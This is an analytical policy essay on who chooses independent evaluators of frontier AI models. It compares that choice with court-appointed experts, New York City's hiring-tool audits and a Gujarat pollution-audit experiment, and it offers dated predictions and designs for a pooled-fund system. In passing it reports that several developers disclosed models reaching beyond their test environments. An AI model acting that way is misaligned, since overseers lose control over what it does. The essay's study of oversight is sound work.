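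A licence keeps out unqualified evaluators, but it doesn't settle who chooses among the licensed ones. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised the bill and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. If developers are the customers in that market, verifiers may compete by being quick and agreeable as well as good. The accountability condition is meant to prevent this, but it would work better for common harms, where a verifier builds a record, than for rare disasters, where a lenient verifier might look as good as a strict one for many years.

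Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares it with two rival proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could presumably keep its audit. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is somewhat unclear what evaluators would measure a developer against.

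The SAFE AI Act, another of the three, goes furthest in taking the choice of evaluator away from developers, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties, which should give them their own reason to want thorough testing. But it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

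Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. A developer's draft could be expected to leave evaluators less regulated, but Anthropic also supported the Illinois audit.

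### What happened when New York City required audits

None of the new AI audits has happened yet, but New York City has required a similar one since July 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The employer or the tool's vendor hires the auditor, who must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in either company.

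The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 often counts as a warning sign in US discrimination cases. The law doesn't forbid a tool with a low ratio, but relies on publicity and on other laws against discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

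The researchers could not tell whether this was mass disobedience, although it looks like it. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally weighted factors doesn't need an audit. Nobody outside the company can see how much weight recruiters give the score, and an employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it doesn't have to tell anyone.

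So nobody knows how many of the 391 employers should have posted an audit. If only 20 used a covered tool, 18 reports would be nearly full compliance, but if half did, the compliance rate would be about 9%. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit might mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This could be because most hiring tools treat groups fairly evenly. But employers with worse results could also have decided that the law did not cover them, or stopped using the tool. The published reports can't show whether employers dropped biased tools, which would be a success for the law, or kept them and hid the audits, which would be a failure.

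The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants seldom know that software has rejected them. Three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about such tools didn't reach the right department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

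These were only possible violations, because the Comptroller was also unsure which tools the law covers. Still, the gap between one and 17 suggests that the missing audits are due partly to weak enforcement and not only to employers' discretion. The two problems also make each other worse. An inspector can't easily prove a violation without knowing how recruiters use a score, and an employer that expects no inspection has little reason to decide that the law applies to it.

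Illinois should avoid much of this trouble. Its law defines the companies it covers by revenue and computing power, which leaves less room for argument than a word like "substantially". These companies are also few and well known, so a journalist could quickly check all their websites. New York's experience is more of a warning for the EU's code, under which the developer first decides whether its new model is similar enough to an old one to go without an outside evaluator. But unlike a New York employer, which can simply post nothing, the developer has to justify its decision to the AI Office.

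## Does the court record predict that neutral AI evaluators will go unused?

Probably yes, if a neutral evaluator means one that somebody other than the developer selects. The record gives much less reason to expect developers to refuse outside evaluation altogether, and several already accept it. The argument goes as follows:

1. Where neutral experts are optional and the examined parties can commission their own, people seldom use neutral experts.
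2. Most arrangements for evaluating AI models have both features.
3. The causes that keep neutral experts out of court also operate in AI, or equally strong ones do.
4. So people will seldom use neutral AI evaluators, unless something else compels or rewards it.

The author infers that developers will not use neutral AI evaluators unless compelled or rewarded, but none of the court studies draws this conclusion. Compulsion here means a legal duty, and a reward means a benefit that a law, contract or insurance policy sets out in advance. The definition of reward is narrow because any developer that accepts a neutral evaluator presumably hopes to gain something. If every hoped-for gain counted as a reward, the prediction could never be wrong. Under this definition, it would be wrong if developers used neutral evaluators just to look responsible.

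### How often do parties ask when the choice is theirs?

The usual figure for American courts, roughly one appointment per 200 trials, includes neutral experts proposed by judges as well as those proposed by parties. AI developers mostly have no equivalent of a judge who can propose one, so the parties' own record is a better guide. Parties made the first suggestion in 7 of the 61 appointments for which Cecil and Willging had this information, or about 11%. If that share applies to all appointments, parties prompted roughly one appointment per 1,700 trials.

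This estimate depends on the earlier guess about how long the judges had served, and parties might have asked more often if judges had never taken the initiative. But even at three times the estimated rate, requests from parties would have been very rare.

Countries that routinely use neutral experts have rules that favor them. In Germany the court's expert is the default, and in England a party needs permission to call its own expert. Where the choice was open, as with New York's panel of doctors, few people used it. The Brandeis case is an exception, since Posner was free to appoint nobody, but he had argued for neutral experts for two decades, which few judges have done.

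There is less evidence from outside lawsuits. In a lawsuit, one side usually gains the money the other loses, whereas a developer and the public both lose if a model does serious harm. A developer therefore has some reason to want an honest evaluation for its own use, which may be why developers give evaluators access. It has less reason to let somebody else pick the evaluator or publish the results.

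### Are neutral evaluators optional in AI?

As of early December 2026, neutral AI evaluators are optional almost everywhere. Illinois will require an audit but lets the developer choose the auditor. The main exception is the European Commission's power to appoint experts under Article 92 of the AI Act, and the Commission decides each time whether to use it.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord creates no new regulatory requirements either. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with evaluations of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and might gain from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined.

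The timetable widens the gap. According to Stan, each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January, so a company can hire its auditor before it finishes writing the standards that the auditor will presumably check. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Under the accord, auditors do some of the assessment, but companies still write much of the standard they are assessed against.

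This could change quickly. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) describes the White House task force starting in October, so early 2027 is a natural time to look for new proposals.

### Do the causes found in courts apply to AI?

| Cause in courts | What it looks like in AI | Compared with courts |
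|---|---|---|
| Cost | The fee is small for a developer, but a delayed release could be expensive | Fee weaker, delay stronger |
| Adversarial culture | No tradition of rival experts, though US officials want companies to police themselves | Weaker |
| Decision-makers' reluctance | Few officials can appoint an evaluator at all | Stronger |
| Late recognition | Routine tests are predictable, but new dangers can appear during development | Mixed |
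| Finding neutral people | Few qualified evaluators, many with ties to developers | Stronger |
| Loss of control | Secrets, publicity and release dates are all at risk | Stronger |

The fee should not deter any developer that the Illinois law covers. A review at the FCA's recent average of £2.5 million would cost the smallest of them less than 1% of a year's revenue, a lighter burden than many litigants would face in paying for a neutral expert.

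A developer has little reason to care about the price of a review, but strong reason to care about who sets its timetable. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $1 billion a year (an invented figure). Each day's delay postpones about $2.7 million of revenue, and a four-week delay postpones about $77 million, more than twenty times the cost of the review. The developer will collect some of that money later, but it may lose customers to a rival that releases first. An evaluator who works alongside the developer during training need not delay the release.

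Judges' respect for the adversarial system was largely a belief that supplying evidence was somebody else's job, and officials in Washington have a similar belief about checking AI companies. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms in much the same way. AI developers and evaluators do lack the courts' centuries-old tradition of hiring rival witnesses, and Anthropic says it wants its evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. But an official who thinks companies should check themselves is unlikely to appoint somebody else to do it.

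Most American officials have no power to appoint a neutral AI evaluator. An order from June 2026 gives national security agencies a voluntary 30-day window to look at the models most capable of cyberattacks, but no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). A judge has to decide the case and may need an expert's help, whereas the developer usually decides whether to release an AI model. The European Commission is the closest equivalent to a judge, but the American court record suggests that it may not use its power to appoint experts.

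Judges often notice too late that they need an expert, partly because each case is new to them. AI developers, however, know that another model is coming and that somebody should test whether it could help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. For such routine questions, AI evaluation is more like Rubin's asbestos docket than an ordinary trial, but unexpected behavior is harder to plan for. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. An evaluator who arrives just before a release may miss such incidents.

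A shortage of neutral people was probably not the main obstacle in court, but it could be a serious one in AI. At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said there was no clear framework for judging which evaluators were trustworthy and in what areas. Developers and evaluators have gained experience since then, but the pool is still small.

A court can appoint an expert who has little equipment, but someone testing an AI model needs access to it and enough computing power to run it many times. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the resources it requires, such as computing power, data, funding and model access. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In one joint exercise, Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud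 and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. Across the African projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources never had more than partial independence.

Twelve projects are a small sample, and they differ greatly from an audit of a leading developer. But a public body could run into the same problem if it assigned an evaluator and let the developer control access. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, but computing credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, METR controls its donations but only partly controls its free tokens.

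Neutral experts seem to go unused mainly because the parties lose control over the process. A litigant who accepts a neutral expert usually risks one case, while a developer that accepts a neutral evaluator may risk its release date, its reputation with every customer and the methods that keep it ahead of rivals. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment, even though it had chosen METR and presumably trusted it, so it would probably be at least as careful with an evaluator it had not chosen.

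Judges' attitudes explain much of the court record because judges make most of the appointments. In AI, developers make most of the choices, so their fears should matter more than anyone's legal philosophy. Overall, the causes of disuse seem at least as strong in AI as in court, but this is a judgment about incentives, since nobody has surveyed developers as Cecil and Willging surveyed judges.

### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

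The lack of a neutral evaluator does more damage in AI than the lack of a neutral expert does in most trials. A court without a neutral expert usually still hears from two hired experts, but without a neutral evaluator, the public may hear only from the developer and someone the developer invited. No opposing party has the documents, access or budget to reply.

That makes neutral evaluators more valuable but not more likely to be used. It does remove one excuse for not using them. About half the judges in Jurs's survey agreed that the parties' own experts made neutral ones unnecessary, and a regulator could hardly say the same about a single evaluator whom the developer picked. But this matters only if there is a regulator with the power to change that arrangement.

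Developers also have a reputation to protect. Unlike most litigants, who never see the judge or jury again, a developer deals every week with customers, insurers, governments and the public. If it publishes no outside evaluation, they may assume it has something to hide, as buyers do with sellers who offer no proof of quality. Reputation already seems to have some effect, since Altman promised evaluators employee-like access within weeks of Amodei promising it in September.

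Business customers want reassurance too. Desai describes a new service from an accountants' professional body and the company AIUC that combines a standard examination of a firm's data controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The providers presumably expect demand for it.

This pressure mostly rewards having an outside evaluator, though, not a neutral one. A customer can easily see which developers have published an evaluation, but finding out who picked the evaluator takes more effort. When every developer picks its own, a customer learns nothing by asking, just as a court learns nothing from a party's failure to request a neutral expert.

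One developer could change this by letting someone else choose its evaluator. People would then read more into its rivals' silence, and the rivals might follow as quickly as Altman followed Amodei. Without a new law, this is the most likely way for the argument to fail.

Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have asked governments to settle whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. Insurers that cover these risks might ask harder questions than ordinary customers, because they pay when something goes wrong, but an insurer that excludes a risk has little reason to pay anyone to measure it.

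Governments, unlike judges, can also run the tests themselves. In May 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none, and experts from across the government can take part.

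These agreements are the best evidence against the argument because they show that developers sometimes accept neutral evaluators voluntarily. The developers don't choose CAISI's staff, and no law required them to sign. They may have wanted the goodwill of a government that can regulate them or buy from them, but goodwill is not a reward set out in advance, so that motive doesn't make the agreements consistent with the argument.

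AI companies may accept government testing because it takes away little of their control. The tests focus on national security, the government has no general power to block a release, and outsiders see little of the process. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that in August the White House declined to publish a framework for evaluating models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. The argument that neutral evaluators will go unused therefore holds better for those who can publish than for government testers who report mainly to other officials.

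Government testing could also make assigned evaluators less likely. Federal judges in the 1998 survey were far more willing to question the parties' experts themselves than to appoint an expert. Officials with their own laboratory may likewise see little need to assign an outside evaluator.

Two other differences reduce the harm done when developers choose. The pool of evaluators is so small that shopping around is difficult. If one evaluator in five would be lenient, a developer that approached ten at random would find a lenient one 89% of the time, but one that approached four would succeed only 59% of the time. (Developers don't search at random, because evaluators publish their work and everybody knows roughly what they think.)

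A neutral evaluator may also be less useful in AI than in court, because nearly all the evidence comes from the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and only at the highest could the auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. In the school case, by contrast, the judge's expert could recommend testing the ground itself. A neutral evaluator who has to rely on the developer's word is still better placed to report bad news than one the developer chose, but the advantage is smaller.

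### What about developers that invited evaluators in?

Four developers took part in METR's early 2026 pilot, two supported the Illinois audit law, and six signed the accord. This is strong evidence that developers do not avoid all scrutiny, although someone who had read only the court studies might have expected them to keep outsiders away.

It is much weaker evidence about neutral evaluators, because in each arrangement the developer chooses the evaluator or agrees to one that asks to do the evaluation. Litigants also hire plenty of experts of their own choosing. The comparison is a little unfair to developers, though, because a litigant would hardly give its own expert the right to publish criticism of its case, and Anthropic gave METR something close to that right. An AI evaluator that is chosen by the developer but can publish its findings falls somewhere between a hired witness and a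 neutral one.

The improvement in evaluators' terms during 2026 may mean that developers are moving towards independence step by step, starting with access and publication and leaving the choice of evaluator for later. Alternatively, evaluators chosen by developers may be a substitute that reduces the pressure for anything stronger. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

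The evidence so far slightly favours the second reading. Access and publication rights improved over the year, but control over the selection of evaluators hardly changed. Anthropic's stated preference for pooled or government funding is encouraging, but it doesn't address who chooses the evaluator. However, a year is a short time, and a developer that wanted an assigned evaluator today would have trouble finding anyone to assign one.

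### Predictions

The predictions separate three outcomes for the six companies that signed the accord:

- **No outside evaluation.** The company has not publicly named any outside organisation that is examining its models or safety practices with non-public access.
- **Evaluation by a chosen evaluator.** The company picked the evaluator, including from an official list, or could have replaced it with another of its choice.
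- **Evaluation by an assigned evaluator.** A third party picked the evaluator, and the company could object only for a stated reason such as a conflict of interest or a security risk.

Tests by government institutes don't count towards any of these, because the developer can't choose who works there but can usually refuse the test. The probabilities are the author's judgments in early December 2026, not the output of a model.

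| By | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2027 | At least four of the six companies have a publicly named, chosen evaluator | 80% |
| 28 February 2027 | At least one of the six still has no outside evaluation | 60% |
| 31 December 2027 | None of the six has had an evaluation by an assigned evaluator | 93% |
| 31 December 2028 | At most two of the six have had a model verified in Connecticut's voluntary pilot | 80% |
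| 31 December 2028 | The European Commission has publicly appointed outside experts under Article 92 no more than twice | 85% |
| 31 March 2029 | Every audit published under the Illinois law came from an auditor the developer chose | 90% |

The February date allows two months after the accord's deadline because the promise quoted in The Jerusalem Post is to hire an auditor, not to announce one. A company that hires an auditor without announcing it could still count here as having no outside evaluation. This is harsh, but outsiders can't check an evaluator whose name they don't know.

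Getting most of these predictions right would be only weak evidence that the court record predicts how AI evaluators will be used. New institutions usually take years to set up, so someone who had never heard of Rule 706 might also predict that few assigned evaluators will be at work by the end of 2027. The Article 92 prediction is a better test because the Commission already has the power to make appointments, so the prediction tests whether it will use that power. Regular use, say five or more appointments by the end of 2028, would suggest that the behavior of American judges is a poor predictor of how regulators behave.

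An even better test would be for a credible organisation to offer, before the end of 2028, to select a qualified evaluator for any developer that chose to ask, much as CASE found experts for judges. On this argument, at most one of the six companies would use the service in its first year (80%). Low use would be informative because the companies could no longer say that nobody was available to select an evaluator.

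The argument would be wrong if, by the end of 2028, two or more of the six developers had accepted assigned evaluators who were free to publish their conclusions, with neither a legal duty to accept them nor a reward set out in advance. The chance of that is perhaps 5%. Acceptance forced by law would not count against the argument, since its conclusion makes an exception for compulsion. If most of the six had no outside evaluation by then, that would disprove the idea that reputation keeps developers inviting evaluators in, but not the argument itself.

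## Which rules would get neutral AI evaluators used?

The rule most likely to get neutral evaluators used would be a law requiring each large developer to accept an assigned evaluator and pay for it through a common fund. Unlike voluntary AI agreements, the law would be compulsory, and developers would neither choose their evaluators nor pay them directly. Nobody has tried this with AI. The best evidence that it could make evaluations more honest comes from an experiment on polluting factories in India.

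### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of its dirtier factories since 1996, and at first each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator, the factories and the auditors all agreed that these audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the state could ban anyone who filed false reports. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time), but plants paid only 24,000 on average, so some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements.

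Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly placed 233 of them in the new system for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
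3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but repeat visits found that only 41% did. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the repeat visits. The new system cut that gap to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. So the false reports came largely from the incentives, and keeping bad firms off a register would not have fixed them.

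The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, puts the fall at 28%. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves the effect. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An accurate AI evaluation would probably also need somebody ready to act on it.

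More frequent ordinary inspections did less. In a separate arm of the experiment, inspectors visited four times a year instead of two. A preliminary analysis in a longer report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), found no significant fall in pollution.

The experiment can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts would fail alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would keep winning work despite the occasional repeat visit. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the measurements would still have a reason to invent them, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked could take a bribe. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard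 deviation when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. A government that copied only the random assignment couldn't count on the 80%.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) calls the old system a straw man and points out that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. It is unsurprising that auditors lied for the clients who picked and paid them, but the comparison is still useful because AI developers mostly pick their evaluators too. The gain would probably be smaller in AI, since nobody suggests that METR makes up its results.

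Assignment also did not increase participation. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year under either system, although some may have been exempt.

Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that funded the experiment. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits whom. In explaining the reform, 3ie mentions that a court had already made audits compulsory and that industry and the auditors agreed the system wasn't working. AI developers have not agreed to anything like that, apart from Anthropic's stated preference for pooled or government funding.

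### Why issuers still choose their credit rating agencies

A bank that sells bonds usually chooses and pays the agency that rates them. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could try another, and top grades went to securities backed by risky mortgages. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

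In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to change this. A board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have assigned an agency to give the first rating of each new structured product, the type of loan bundle at the centre of the crisis. Issuers could still have bought further ratings. But negotiators from the two houses of Congress replaced the plan with a study, after which the SEC was to set up an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. SEC staff finished the study in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in 2013. The SEC never set up the system, and issuers still choose which agencies rate their products.

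This proposal came soon after a disaster and had the support of a large Senate majority, but it still failed once an agency could decide whether to act. This is only one case, but it suggests that an AI law should require the assignments itself rather than leave them to a later study.

### A pooled fund with a separate administrator

Kalkar and colleagues have the most detailed plan for AI. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and one body would decide which evaluators qualify. A fund administrator, housed in that body but governed separately, would collect the fees, assign the evaluators and pay them. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the administrator. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that carry out or promote evaluations, so they might gain from such a fund.

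Other industries have long used compulsory fees. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of their products, but they do not choose the reviewer. Voluntary funds depend more on the donor. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals of the company's content decisions, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million over six years. The trust, rather than Meta, holds the members' contracts, but the board can't continue for long unless Meta keeps adding money.

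Here is how an evaluation might run under the plan, with invented figures and events:

1. **Fee.** Six developers must pay $30 million a year between them. One of the largest pays $6 million in January, before anyone knows who will evaluate it.
2. **Bids.** The administrator invites bids to test whether the developer's next model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Three evaluators send plans listing their methods, their staff and the evidence they need.
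3. **Assignment.** A committee rejects one bidder for having no biologist. The other two ask for $2 million and $2.4 million. The committee picks the dearer one, because the cheaper one evaluated the same developer last year.
4. **Objection.** The developer complains that the winner has criticised it in public. It may object only to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, so the assignment stands.
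5. **Access dispute.** The evaluator asks for a version of the model without safeguards, and for records of the biology texts that the developer removed from the training data. The developer supplies the model but offers only a summary of the records. An arbitration authority decides that the evaluator may read the records on the developer's premises but not copy them.
6. **Payment.** The fund pays $800,000 when the evaluator has collected its data, the same again when it hands over the evidence, and the rest on delivery of the final report. The findings make no difference to the amount.
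7. **Report.** The evaluator finds that the safeguards fail against one kind of request. The developer fixes the problem and the evaluator tests again. They still disagree about one conclusion, so a second group of evaluators reviews it at the fund's expense.
8. **Publication.** The developer and the body that approves evaluators receive the full report. The public gets a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits.

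If the developer had withheld the records anyway, the evaluator could have reported that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This rule is sensible because a developer could otherwise pass by hiding evidence.

Publication is the weakest part of the plan. Outsiders might learn less from the short public statement than from what METR has already published about Anthropic, even after Anthropic's redactions. They would then have a more independent evaluator but could check less of its reasoning.

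### Giving developers a reason to take part

The pooled fund needs a law to make companies pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would require less from Congress. It would accredit AI auditors, assign them audits as a neutral intermediary, and finance them through an industry fee, though the fee would be opt-in.

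A clearinghouse like this would help developers that want an assigned evaluator, because today they have nobody to ask. It would do much less about developers that prefer to choose their own. CASE offered judges a similar service, and there is little sign that it led to many more appointments. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a fund run by an independent nonprofit, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool their money. That would remove a legal worry for developers that want to join, but it would not give other developers a reason to join.

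Developers might use neutral AI evaluators if a rule rewarded them for it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes how companies that opt in to review by an independent verification organization (IVO) get a trusted signal and legal clarity in return. Connecticut already lets a developer use verification as evidence in some lawsuits, but the developer picks the IVO. A state could instead reserve that benefit for evaluations by an assigned evaluator.

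Strong protection in court, as in the early drafts of California's law, would be less risky if developers couldn't choose a lenient certifier. The protection still shouldn't be complete, because injured people would lose out when an assigned evaluator made an honest mistake.

Governments could also require audits of the AI they buy, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. Suppose a government spends $200 million a year with a developer that keeps 30% as profit. If the contract required an assigned evaluation, refusing would cost the developer $60 million a year, ten times the fee in the example above. The developer might still refuse if it expected the evaluation to delay an important release or thought the government couldn't manage without its model. Officials can often change purchasing requirements without a new law, so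 this is probably the quickest of the stronger measures.

### Blinded experts and conflict rules

Some measures would let the developer decide whether to ask for an evaluation but weaken the evaluator's loyalty to the developer. Christopher Robertson, a law professor, proposed such a measure for lawsuits in 2010, in which a litigant asks an intermediary for an expert opinion. The intermediary picks a qualified expert and sends the case file without revealing which side asked. The litigant can then use the opinion in court or drop it.

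In a 2012 experiment, Robertson and David Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial in which either one side's medical expert or neither side's was blinded. Having the blinded expert roughly doubled a side's odds of a favourable verdict, which gives litigants a selfish reason to ask for one. By contrast, mock jurors in the experiment by Brekke and colleagues gave a court-appointed expert no extra weight. Blinding should also reduce experts' bias towards the side that hired them, which Murrie and colleagues found.

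Blinding would be harder in AI, because evaluators nearly always know whose model they are testing. An intermediary could hide whether the developer, an insurer or a government customer requested the test. It could also remove the names from transcripts of several developers' models and have a separate team judge which responses were dangerous, though the team might still recognize a model by its style.

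The intermediary would also have to disclose how many opinions a developer had requested. Otherwise the developer could keep requesting opinions until it got a lenient one, and hide the unfavorable ones.

Evaluators have started writing their own rules about conflicts of interest. In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Kalkar and colleagues praise a rule that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or a close relative directly hold shares. The rule comes from 2025 guidance by Conrad Stosz and others, which is probably AEF-1. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

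These rules are easy to adopt and worth having, but Gujarat's old system gives reason to expect little from them. Its auditors reported what their clients wanted despite strict rules on paper. A rule about shares also doesn't address friendships or the hope of being invited back.

### Which measures have been tested?

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled pay and repeat checks together | One large randomised experiment, on pollution audits |
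| A bonus for accuracy | Suggestive evidence from the same experiment |
| Compulsory fees for a reviewer the company doesn't choose | Long use in US drug regulation |
| Assignment by bids through a separate administrator | Proposed for AI |
| An opt-in clearinghouse | Proposed for AI; a similar service for judges seems to have had little effect |
| Legal or purchasing benefits only for assigned evaluations | An idea, with no trial |
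| Blinded experts | A mock-jury experiment on how persuasive they are |
| Conflict disclosure and recusal | Written standards, but no test of whether they make AI evaluations more accurate |

No one has run a controlled test of any of these rules with AI evaluators, though a small one would be fairly easy. A funder could pay several evaluators to examine the same public model, tell some that the developer had commissioned the work and others that a regulator had, and compare their reports.

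### Objections to assignment

Random assignment suited Gujarat because every auditor measured the same few pollutants in the same way. AI evaluators specialise, and someone who is good at testing for cyberattacks may know little about biology. Bidding solves much of this problem because the committee considers competence before price and can let a specialist join as a subcontractor. But if only one evaluator can do the job, the administrator will have to assign the one the developer would probably have picked anyway, though the terms of payment and publication would still be better. Kalkar and colleagues also quote CDT's warning that evaluators and developers' staff often think alike about AI's risks and could form a "monoculture". Assigning evaluators from the same small pool would not change this.

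Developers will object that assigned evaluators may leak their secrets. They already take this risk with evaluators they invite, but they can vet those first. Under the pooled fund, the body that approves evaluators would check their security, and an evaluator that mishandled secrets could lose its approval and face legal action. The most sensitive material could stay on the developer's premises. Kalkar and colleagues concede that nobody has established how much protection is enough. A cautious government could start with questions that evaluators can answer with little secret information, such as whether a model's safeguards work, before assigning them to study training methods.

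Political control of the assigner is a harder problem. An administration could send friendly evaluators to a company it liked and hostile ones to a company it didn't. The Federation of American Scientists thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, yet the clearinghouse it proposes would be federal. Moving the job to a nonprofit would only partly solve this. Brundage and colleagues and Kalkar and colleagues treat the board that oversees US company auditors, which is a nonprofit, as a model. But the SEC appoints that board's members and removed its chairman in 2021.

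Gujarat's software offers a better answer because it chooses by lottery, which leaves nobody to pressure over the choice. But a lottery conflicts with the need to match evaluators' skills to the question, and any committee that can select for competence can also select for loyalty. A reasonable compromise would be to let experts decide who is qualified for each type of question, publish that list in advance, and draw the evaluator from it by lot. A government could still try to pack the list, but it would have to do so in public and before it knew which evaluator each company would get.

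Assignment could also be slow. In the example above, the bids might take four weeks, the objection one and the access dispute two, so seven weeks could pass before any testing began. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months. It would therefore be better to assign an evaluator to each developer for about two years than to assign one to each model. The evaluator could then settle most access disputes once and be in place before the next model arrived. Duflo and colleagues likewise suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. The assignment should have a fixed end, because a longer one gives the evaluator and developer more time to become friends.

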